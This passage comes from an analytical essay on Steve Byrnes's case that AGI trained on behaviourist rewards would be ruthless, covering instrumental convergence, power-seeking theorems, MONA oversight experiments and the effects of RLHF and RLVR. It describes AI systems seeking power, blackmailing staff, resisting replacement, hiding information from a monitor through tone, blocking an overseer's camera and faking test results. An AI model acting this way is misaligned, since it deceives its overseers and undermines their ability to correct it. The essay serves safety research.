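Byrnes's first reason is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as survival and resources. These would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Steve Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. Byrnes applies it even to an AI that wants only its own reward signal, since a copy of the AI outside the laboratory could blackmail the staff into setting that signal to its maximum.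 In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that existing arguments and case studies strongly suggest such subgoals will emerge whatever the initial goal.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that Bostrom's statement treats separate claims as one. Power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent can pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

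Byrnes can accept this distinction, because he thinks behaviourist rewards fail to produce values like Thorstad's. His conclusion then depends heavily on the earlier premises about what such rewards teach. Thorstad doubts that training would leave an AI so indifferent to people. He argues that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless, and that language models already understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about brain-like AGI, because a schemer would also have refused, and because a brain-like AGI could understand morality and still have a critic that gave it no weight.

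Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, discuss another objection, Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that extreme power doesn't generally promote a goal better than moderate power does. An AI might also find specialised methods that work better than gathering power, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior AI, and that it could use specialised methods and gather power at the same time. They also distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limits in time or space. Extreme power would help with many open-ended goals.

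This is a good reply for open-ended goals, but it doesn't settle whether training produces them. An agent that only wants its grader to approve today's draft has little reason to seek global power, while one that wants approval for every draft it will ever write has a reason to prevent anyone from replacing it or the grader.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner and Shah, who both dispute parts of Byrnes's argument, helped write the best-known mathematical treatment of instrumental convergence, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019). The paper analyses which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have in a given environment.

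Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and can either let somebody switch it off or enter a room. It can't reverse either choice. The room has two places, A and B, and the agent can stay in either of them forever. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the three final states (switched off, A and B) in six ways. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four, so entering the room is optimal in two thirds of the cases. Any other three different numbers would give the same result.

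The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the long-run outcomes reachable through one action include a copy of those reachable through another, and the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining options. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single game-over state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. So most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

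Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\*(s) is the best return available from the state, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent places has a power of 2/3, and one with a thousand such places has a power of about 0.999.

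The proof applies to optimal agents in environments with finitely many states, all of them fully visible to the agent. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its long-run average reward. If the agent in the example cared only about its next reward, it would compare being switched off with standing in the doorway of the room, and each would be better for about half of the reward functions. An optimal action may also lead to less power. In one environment that Turner and colleagues construct, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for most of them.

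They state that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the actual reward function isn't chosen at random.

Thorstad objects to predicting what agents will do by counting the states available to them. Suppose designers replace the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions, so one could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't show what agents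 will do in the original example either.

Dreamland is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker objection to the informal idea. An agent that wants something in the outside world, such as a cure for cancer, has no reason to prefer one sheep to another, and it would lose its influence over the cure if it entered Dreamland. Byrnes argues from goals of this kind and doesn't assume that training picks goals at random.

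Turner has since criticised his own result for a different reason. In a note added in May 2023 to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called its narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorem treats the reward function as the goal that an agent pursues, an assumption he had argued against in 2022. A trained agent may be far from optimal for its reward function and may pursue a different goal, so counting reward functions doesn't measure what goals trained agents have.

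Turner's follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It requires only that an agent's decision-making be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. If the settings can redirect an agent to any of the three final states, and most of those states are inside the room, then more settings will lead it into the room than keep it out. The result covers many imperfect agents, including some that learn. But it still treats all settings as equally likely, and developers don't choose settings at random.

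### Power that pays off too late

Shah raised a different objection in the comments under the "Behaviorist" post. Developers reward an AI for what it does over a limited period. He argued that training should make the AI want power only if power increases its reward within that period, which is currently short. He accepted that things might still go wrong, but thought this justified Byrnes in saying "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed".

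A discount factor has a similar effect, though it works gradually. If a plan costs 1 now and returns 100 after *n* steps, its value is

−1 + 100γⁿ.

With γ = 0.99, this is positive only if the payoff comes within about 458 steps, which is less than eight minutes if a step lasts a second and about fifteen months if it lasts a day. Increasing the payoff ten-thousand-fold, from 100 to a million, only triples the limit, to about 1,374 steps. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 extends it to about 4,600 steps, even with the original payoff of 100.

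Byrnes agrees that existing reinforcement learning is limited in this way, but he thinks brain-like AGI would be different. People can imagine a plan that takes decades, judge whether its consequences seem good, and pursue it. His ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan, though the boy's past rewards can't have covered that long a period. In Byrnes's theory of the brain, the critic rates a thought when it occurs. If short-term rewards have taught the boy to like admiration, the thought of winning it at forty can appeal to him now. The simple algorithm would discount the imagined reward according to how far off it is, but a brain-like agent might not apply any fixed discount.

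Byrnes is right that past rewards don't set a maximum length for a planner's plans. But his son is better evidence that people can want distant things than that they will work for them. Talking about a career probably pleases the boy's parents today, and the plan doesn't yet require him to give up much. Adults who save for a pension are a better example, since they give up money now for a retirement they have never experienced. But many people save too little, or save only because their employer arranges it. A brain-like AGI could therefore have long-term wants that are too weak to outweigh its immediate ones, and Byrnes hasn't shown that this would be rare.

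Shah's objection is also weaker than it seems, because it works best for slow agents with short tasks. Power is often useful early, so even an agent with a short task can benefit from seeking it. Extra computing time helps with a task due this afternoon, and an AI that works much faster than people could acquire a lot of computing time before then. One commenter expects T to grow to a year or even ten years, because many of the most valuable tasks for AI depend on long memory.

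### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

Developers could also limit T deliberately. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make agents safer. Shah is the senior author of a more detailed proposal from Google DeepMind, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested in three small experiments. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training looks only at the present step, while a far-sighted overseer judges whether the step will be useful later. It works like this:

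1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. The overseer rewards any immediate merit of the action and adds an approval score, which is a forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing how things turn out.
3. Training adjusts the agent's tendency to take that action according to those two numbers alone. Rewards for later actions don't count towards it.
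4. The agent takes its next action, and the process repeats.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a high r + γV(s′), where V is the critic's estimate of future reward. MONA in effect sets γ to zero and uses the overseer's estimate of the future instead. If an early action helps only by setting up a later trick, and the overseer doesn't see why it would help, the agent isn't rewarded for it. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval score for the current action, for example by misleading the person who gives it.

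In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, then a program that did little more than pass them. It earned high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Trained with MONA on the same rewards at each step, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

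The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The applications were designed so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the same application came from an Englishwoman, it stressed that her income and expenses left very little to spare. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

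The monitor seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still used the hidden code. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment therefore shows that two steps of a task can become coordinated without the overseer seeing it, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide something.

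In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole added 1 to the reward, each step subtracted 0.01, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the honest route took 10 steps and the trick took 30, the total rewards would be 0.9 and 1.7. An agent with a long horizon learned the trick, but a MONA agent didn't. The experiment also included horizons in between, which count the rewards for the next few steps before relying on approval. Longer horizons tended to improve performance but made the trick more likely. The agent needed a longer horizon to do well when the overseer's forecasts were poor, but even with very noisy forecasts, some horizons gave good performance without the trick.

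The protection depends on how the overseer produces the forecasts. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of a model made the decision, and the approval score depended on the result. The trained model soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden code returned. Judging an action by its actual consequences, even indirectly, can therefore bring back the problem MONA is meant to remove.

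The experiments show that MONA can work, but only in settings designed to contain a multi-step trick. Two of the three involve only two steps. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as a flattering answer or a program that stores the expected outputs of its tests, so its short horizon gives no protection if one step is long enough to do serious damage.

### Byrnes's objection to MONA

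A MONA reward is still behaviourist as long as the overseer judges only what the agent does. A powerful AI trained this way that had no wish to escape would therefore be a counterexample to Byrnes's claim that all such rewards are doomed. He rules this out mainly because he thinks MONA would keep an AI from becoming capable enough. This is consistent with his *Self-dialogue*, which limits the claim to rewards that lead to powerful AGI, but it means his case against MONA is a forecast about ability rather than motives.

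Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA probably reduces performance. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. They still think MONA could produce superhuman AI, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one, and because an overseer could consult a team of researchers or a prediction market. But they don't recommend it for present systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

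How much ability an agent loses under MONA probably depends on how well the final outcome measures what people want. In Go, winning is the goal, so restricting an agent to moves that people understand can only hold it back. In the programming experiment, the measured outcome was misleading, and MONA produced the better programmer. An AGI that invents technologies would face both situations. A test flight gives clear information about a rocket design, and training that couldn't use the result would lose that information. A favourable review is much less reliable evidence that a scientific paper is right. Byrnes's objection is therefore plausible for engineering and less convincing for work that people can judge only by reading it.

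His second, more tentative worry is that training meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones as well. Farquhar and colleagues similarly admit that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step tricks but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't attempt them for reasons of its own. An overseer who keeps rewarding steps towards a distant goal might teach a brain-like agent to care about that goal, and the agent could then plan for it in ways the overseer never approved.

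Byrnes thinks the training of language models has so far resembled MONA in some respects, and that this has limited the damage from RLHF and RLVR. He warns that RLVR may lose this resemblance as researchers continue to give up safety for ability. The commenter who expects T to grow says many valuable tasks may be hard to divide into steps small enough for an overseer to judge one at a time.

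## Whether great competence requires ruthlessness

Byrnes's main objection to MONA is that safer training would leave an AI less capable. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues more broadly that only the pursuit of outcomes can take an AI far beyond human knowledge, and that an AI pursuing outcomes will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it.

Byrnes first points out that an AI choosing its actions at random would almost never start a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science. If an AI does such things, something must explain how it finds the few actions that work, and he thinks only two explanations are plausible in practice.

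One way for an AI to be highly competent is to have goals and search for actions that will achieve them. Reinforcement-learning agents and planning programs work this way, and their designers built them to raise a score by any available means. Byrnes thinks such algorithms turn harmless-sounding aims into extreme ones, so that an agent meant to make its user happy might forcibly drug the user. He adds that people who built these agents in the 2010s know from experience how ruthless the agents are when they work at all.

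The other explanation is imitation, through which language models pick up ordinary human decency along with people's skills. But Byrnes thinks imitation can't get far past what people already know. He argues that if language models keep relying on it, they will never become superintelligent, and somebody will eventually build superintelligence by another method. If developers change language models so that they can go far beyond human knowledge, the models will have to draw fully on the pursuit of outcomes. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from another method, but he thinks it would be ruthless by default either way.

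Byrnes gives little support for his claim that there are only two explanations. When a commenter asked for some, he granted that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He said that if some other approach plausibly did, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess about present research, but it doesn't rule out a method nobody has thought of. Byrnes himself expects superintelligence to come from an algorithm nobody has invented yet.

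### The sealed box

The optimist in Byrnes's post objects that people don't go far beyond their training either, since even a world expert usually adds only a little to what others have done. Byrnes replies that humanity as a whole has gone very far. With the same kind of brain they had in the Pleistocene, people invented language, science and the world economy without anyone teaching them how.

Byrnes therefore proposes a test in which millions of AIs are sealed in a box with a virtual world to live in for the equivalent of thousands of years. The test is whether they would invent new sciences, and further sciences that build on those. People in the box would, but Byrnes thinks today's language models could not.

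Byrnes thinks language models lack continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models don't remember one conversation when the next begins. Developers partly make up for this with stored notes and longer context windows, which let a model read more text at once. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that these methods preserve information but don't create understanding, and that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old expert.

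Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra. He predicts that a language model trained only on text with no trace of the subject, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't cover. He notes that nobody has run the experiment. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A language model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can take only a limited number of steps that build on one another, and its weights don't change between tokens. A student would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and sentences she hadn't understood would begin to make sense.

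One commenter answers that a model can write explanations for itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write ones it finds easy to absorb. Byrnes replies that these notes are just more textbook material, which the model must again make sense of within a single pass. He seems to dismiss the idea too quickly, because some explanations are much easier to follow than others, and a model could try many. We would need to run the experiment to find out whether any explanation would be good enough.

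A language model might instead learn how to learn by imitating people who are learning. Byrnes doubts this too. Suppose a model is trained to imitate another program as that program improves at the Atari game *Breakout* over a million rounds of practice, and the developers then freeze the model's weights. The model may be able to play as the program did at any stage covered in training. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to work out, without changing its own weights, what millions of changes to the program's weights would do. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do that is to run the program's learning algorithm, and then the learning no longer comes from imitation. Similarly, a language model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the process by which he learned it, at least not well enough to master a subject nobody has studied.

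Some researchers report that they have trained networks to learn in this way from records of another agent's practice. Byrnes suspects that these networks picked up the teacher's tricks rather than its ability to learn. He proposes testing this by ending the record before the teacher reaches its best performance, then checking whether the student surpasses everything it saw. A commenter who had cited one such paper as a counterexample conceded that its graph didn't show the student doing so.

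The limit may come from present networks rather than from imitation itself. One commenter points out that a perfect imitator of people would invent writing, as people did, and Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy a learning algorithm. People invent things by pursuing outcomes, but most of them also care about others, so an AI that imitated the whole process might acquire both their inventiveness and their restraint. Byrnes predicts that no practical imitator will copy people that completely.

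### Results on open mathematical problems

Mathematics offers a partial test of how far models can go beyond what people know. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose from the 652 still open in August 2026. He picked problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program then checks every step.

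The research institute Epoch AI tested five models with a budget of $300 and 72 working hours per problem. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including any solved without AI. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

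Some of these results are better established than others. A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI had announced by early August, none of which had been through peer review. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many but not all of the October results, and The Next Web reported that month that the company had warned of possible errors in the rest. OpenAI had also not released the model that produced the proofs, so outsiders could not repeat the work.

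Even the verified results don't meet Byrnes's standard. People posed the problems, and the models in Epoch's tests worked from an existing mathematical library and an offline collection of papers. They didn't build a new field and then another on top of it, and their weights didn't change from one problem to the next. They also had Lean to check whether they had succeeded. In March 2026, when a commenter cited another system that relied on Lean, Byrnes replied that people had made progress in mathematics long before proof assistants existed.

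But the results count against a looser version of his claim, that models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already found. Epoch AI notes that the training data of every model it tested ended before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. Byrnes had written in March that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't come up with useful new concepts. Some of the autumn's proofs may contain such a concept, but in September Epoch AI was still waiting for mathematicians to work through Astra's five solutions.

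It is also unclear from the results how much imitation contributed, because OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning as well. Byrnes says he might be confused by results that a model would have had only about a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing after pretraining alone, even with clever sampling. Epoch's figures don't include this probability.

Byrnes's sealed-box test is also a very high standard. One commenter argues that AIs could automate AI research without learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, since people have already developed the fields the AIs would need. Models that fail the test could therefore still change the world greatly, and we couldn't tell from his argument whether they would be ruthless.

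### Whether learning would wear niceness away

Suppose language models could learn in the box after all, by changing their own weights. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If the AIs kept whatever seemed right to them, Byrnes thinks, errors would build on errors until the process broke down. New ideas would need to pass some outside test, such as whether a plan worked, and he thinks such a test amounts to an objective for the AIs to pursue. Over the centuries, more and more of what they knew and did would come from that objective, until almost nothing remained of the niceness they had learned by imitation.

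A commenter points out that people learn from countless observations that merely surprise them, as well as from testing plans. This kind of learning is neither imitation nor obviously dangerous. Byrnes's own theory of the brain includes it, since the cortex builds its model of the world by predicting what comes next and corrects the model when a prediction fails, whatever the learner wants. He is therefore wrong if he means that all new knowledge has to come from pursuing outcomes.

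Surprise explains less about how people decide what to try. Byrnes describes a mathematician who tries a certain kind of proof, fails, and is less likely to try it the next time he meets a similar problem. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning and thinks that nobody becomes an expert in anything without it. An AI that only predicted would still need a way to use its knowledge to make choices.

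Another commenter suggests two further routes. A model could repeatedly think about a problem for a long time and then train on its good answers, or programmers could write conventional software that calls on language models at many points. Byrnes expects repeated self-training to make a model more confident in its mistakes, and so "dumber not smarter". He objects that the software would leave whole new sciences in the context window, where he thinks models can't understand them. He is predicting that both routes will fail, not showing that they would lead to ruthlessness. He grants that it might even be good news if self-training worked, though it could go wrong in other ways.

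The commenter who raised learning from surprise also proposes a way to limit the dilution. Developers already use character training to give a model a certain personality and values, and they could continue it as long as the model keeps learning. Suppose the original training is one unit of data and each century in the box adds another. After 19 centuries, the original training would make up only 5 percent of the total. If a tenth of every new unit were character training, that and the original training would together make up 14.5 percent, and their share would never fall below 10 percent. The commenter thinks such methods would more likely than not keep AIs nice, but is less confident about superintelligence.

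However, character training's share of the data doesn't measure its influence. A tenth might be plenty if the other nine tenths taught nothing about how to treat people, but far too little if they rewarded deception. A proof checker rewards valid proofs, and an AI gains nothing by lying to it unless the checker has a flaw. But AIs that built a civilisation would also have to bargain, manage and compete, and deceiving others sometimes helps with all of these. The character training would also be weaker if its graders judged only behaviour, because they would miss some violations. So the rest of the training wouldn't inevitably dilute the character training, and how far it did would depend on what it rewarded.

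The same commenter is also hopeful because people interpret new experiences through the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. An AI might likewise check each thing it learned against its own character and reject what didn't fit. Byrnes's example of the person who refuses an addictive drug suggests that a mind with foresight can protect its values this way. Small losses would still add up, though. If each round of learning preserved 99 percent of the AI's character, and the next round checked new learning only against what was left, about 37 percent would remain after 100 rounds. An AI that noticed and repaired the losses would keep more. Byrnes asks his critics to explain in detail how the updates would work and where their training data would come from, and the commenter admits to still being far from clear about this.

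### Caring about more than the outcome

Even if superintelligence requires the pursuit of outcomes, an AI could care about other things as well. An AI that wants its user to end up with power might forcibly lock the user away somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible, and hand it over years later. An AI that wants the user to hold power continuously would reject this plan, because it takes power away from the user at the start. Byrnes uses this toy example to distinguish a consequentialist preference, which concerns how the world ends up, from a preference that also concerns what happens along the way.

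In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says he strongly expects superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to accomplish ambitious things is to want them accomplished. But he thinks it could also have other preferences, a combination he calls impure consequentialism. His evidence is that people pursue outcomes well enough to build a civilisation, yet most of them aren't ruthless, which he attributes to innate social drives. So on his account, great competence requires consequentialist preferences but not ruthlessness. He thinks a way to build such an AI "probably exists", but he isn't certain, because a mind like a kind human's might require a human body and a childhood among other people, at human speed.

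Byrnes originally contrasted this view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early advocate of the idea that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He thought Yudkowsky expected AI to behave like a pure consequentialist, at least by default. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had never claimed that AIs can care only about the distant future. Byrnes wasn't persuaded, but he added a note that he might have misread Yudkowsky. Byrnes considers three arguments that impure consequentialism would turn into the pure kind.

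The argument from outside competition is that pure consequentialists would defeat AIs with any scruples. Byrnes doesn't find it strong, because he expects a single superintelligence to take control and prevent rivals from appearing. That AI would only need to be consequentialist enough to do this. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't a pure consequentialist, and Byrnes is confident that an AI equal to a million very fast, telepathic copies of him could prevent any rival from being created. This answer depends on his forecast of a single dominant AI. If many AIs of similar ability competed for a long time, some could lose influence because of their scruples.

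Another argument is that as the AI reflected on what it wanted, its consequentialist preferences would override its other preferences. Byrnes calls this "probably wrong, or at least overstated", though he is a bit uncertain. He thinks people who make the argument often picture the other preferences as rules that the AI grudgingly obeys while it looks for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't look for loopholes, and may put all their intelligence into being a better friend.

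Gillen gives a stronger version, based on what an AI would pass on to its successors. An AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build a successor that wants the same, but an AI that only objects to committing murder itself doesn't, just as someone who can't bear to pick up insects may be glad to have somebody else do it. Byrnes answers with his example of an AI that wants the user to hold power throughout. This wish isn't only about the distant future, but the AI would still want its successors to share it, because it isn't about what the AI itself does.

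Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research adds that an honest and loyal AI, asked to build an honest and loyal successor, would sincerely try. Gillen agrees, but says that nobody knows how to give an AI values sturdy enough to survive large gains in intelligence. The exchange supports Byrnes's view that collapse is not inevitable, since at least some preferences of the other kind could survive, but it doesn't settle whether training would produce them.

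The one argument Byrnes accepts is that training selects for high reward, and in the limit the models that get the most reward will be those that explicitly pursue it and care about nothing else. As training methods improve, real models will approach that limit. Byrnes thinks this danger is real for brain-like AGI, but only because researchers use behaviourist rewards by default. If the reward also depended on the agent's motives, as he thinks it does in people, a ruthless agent could get less reward than an honest one even if it behaved just as well.

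Byrnes explains the advantage of ruthlessness in the comments on the February post. A sufficiently smart ruthless agent can notice and copy whatever works for a kind agent, and it can also do things that the kind agent wouldn't. So unless someone can read the agent's mind, selection should give the kind agent no advantage and will probably favour the ruthless one. A commenter objects that people who only pretended to care about their friends would fail badly, because others would see through them and because it takes effort to keep up two stories. Byrnes replies that people easily keep two stories apart when they discuss a television drama and then its actors. He thinks most people find lying draining for emotional reasons, which an AI without their feelings wouldn't share.

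The argument is convincing for an agent that can copy kindness perfectly and tell when it is safe to stop. A less capable agent might earn more reward by being reliably honest than by constantly judging whether it could get away with dishonesty. The advantage Byrnes describes may therefore appear only late in training, when the agent already has other preferences and perhaps wants to protect them. Byrnes has named an observation that would count against his view. He says he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model using only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without any pretraining on human text, and the model turned out not to be ruthless.

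## What language models show so far

No company is known to have run that experiment. The language models people use all began with pretraining on human text, and most of them seem fairly nice. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts this as some reason to feel good about current models, and he finds it implausible that their niceness merely hides scheming. He therefore needs an explanation for their niceness that gives no reason to expect brain-like AGI to be nice too.

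Byrnes argues that people's kindness to one another is seldom the first step of a plot, so we reasonably take it at face value. He says the same holds for a pretrained model's kindness, because the model produces what people would write. A brain-like AGI would get none of its behaviour from copying text in this way. If it seemed nice, we would have to ask what its rewards had taught it, and Byrnes thinks behaviourist rewards would have taught it to act nice until it had an opportunity to stop.

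He cautions that language models don't always generalise as a person would. Users can get round their training with odd prompts known as jailbreaks, and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. He also points out that the training text includes fiction and raw data, so even a model that imitated it perfectly would not perfectly imitate a person.

Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection: a system that predicts people need not resemble them, just as an actress need not resemble her characters. Byrnes replies that this assumes the human kind of prediction, in which someone expects something and separately decides what to do about it. A pretrained model doesn't make that separate decision, because its prediction is its output. This reply is good for a model that has only been pretrained, but less secure after reinforcement learning, which changes a model's outputs according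 to their results, whether or not a person would have produced those outputs.

### The three-stage picture

Byrnes sorts a model's possible behaviour into three kinds: behaviour that is nice and stays nice, behaviour that looks nice but would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and behaviour that is incoherent, bad-tempered or otherwise useless. His pie chart of the three gives no numbers, but as an illustration, they might make up 60, 5 and 35 percent of a model's behaviour after pretraining. Sincere niceness is much more common than the treacherous kind because it is also much more common in the pretraining text.

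RLHF then removes most of the useless behaviour. The graders can't tell sincere behaviour from treacherous behaviour, so both grow, to about 92 and 8 percent, and the ratio between them stays at 12 to 1. Byrnes thinks language models were at this stage about a year before he wrote, when people said Claude seemed nice and wondered what the worry was about.

RLVR rewards any behaviour that passes the check. Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share and shrink the other two. If each round of training made treacherous behaviour 10 percent more common relative to sincere behaviour, they would be equally common after about 26 rounds.

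He bases this last step partly on his general argument and partly on reports from heavy users that the reasoning models of 2025 lied and cheated more than the models before them. Those reports support a narrower claim, because cheating at a task, for example by faking a test result, doesn't show that a model would betray anyone for power.

The RLHF step is also hard to reconcile with Byrnes's own argument about detection. If graders miss flattery and convenient omissions, then RLHF rewards some of the same dishonesty as RLVR, and the ratio should already get worse at that stage. Byrnes could answer that RLHF, which he describes as a gentle thumb on the scale, changes the model too little for this to matter. But then the amount of training matters as well as the kind of reward, and a model could stay mostly nice under a behaviourist reward if developers stopped training early enough.

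Byrnes suggests thinking of RLVR as a trade-off in which models become more competent but the ratio of sincere to treacherous behaviour gets worse. He expects developers to improve this trade-off by supervising more closely and fixing bugs like those that let models succeed by cheating in early training environments. He doesn't know whether they could gain competence without any increase in treachery. He thinks it would be hard to entirely rule out an AI working out how to get rewarded in training, and that this leads to scheming.

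### How much pretraining contributes

The picture depends on pretraining supplying most of what a model does. Byrnes attributes 99 percent of a model's ability to pretraining, but his example of a difficult proof gives only about 95 percent. In that example, the chance of a correct proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1 percent after pretraining, then to 30 percent after RLHF and RLVR, so pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 orders of magnitude gained.

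For pretraining's share to be 99 percent with the same later steps, the starting probability would have to be about 10⁻²⁴⁸, which is plausible. If an untrained network chooses each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing a particular text falls by a factor of 100,000 with every token, to 10⁻⁵⁰ after ten tokens and 10⁻²⁵⁰ after fifty. A particular proof of 300 tokens would start at 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, which makes pretraining's share 99.8 percent. A correct proof can be worded in many ways, so the real starting probability would be higher, but still extremely small.

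Byrnes can easily defend his 99 percent, but only because the measure is so uninformative. The share grows with the length of the proof, even if reinforcement learning contributes the same amount.

The estimate also concerns ability, while his argument is about motives. In the example, RLHF and RLVR together make the correct proof 300 times as common. If they did the same for a dishonest strategy that the pretrained model used once in a thousand attempts, the model would use it in 30 percent of attempts, even though nearly all of its ability to carry out the strategy came from pretraining. Pretraining's large share explains where the model's possible behaviours come from, including lying, which is common in human text, but it gives much less assurance about which of them later training will select.

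### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Byrnes describes post-training as favouring some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others rather than developing new ones. In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he cites three 2025 papers that support this view.

The first is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR by a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

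pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent. With a large *k*, the measure therefore shows what a model can do, even if it rarely does it.

The researchers tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

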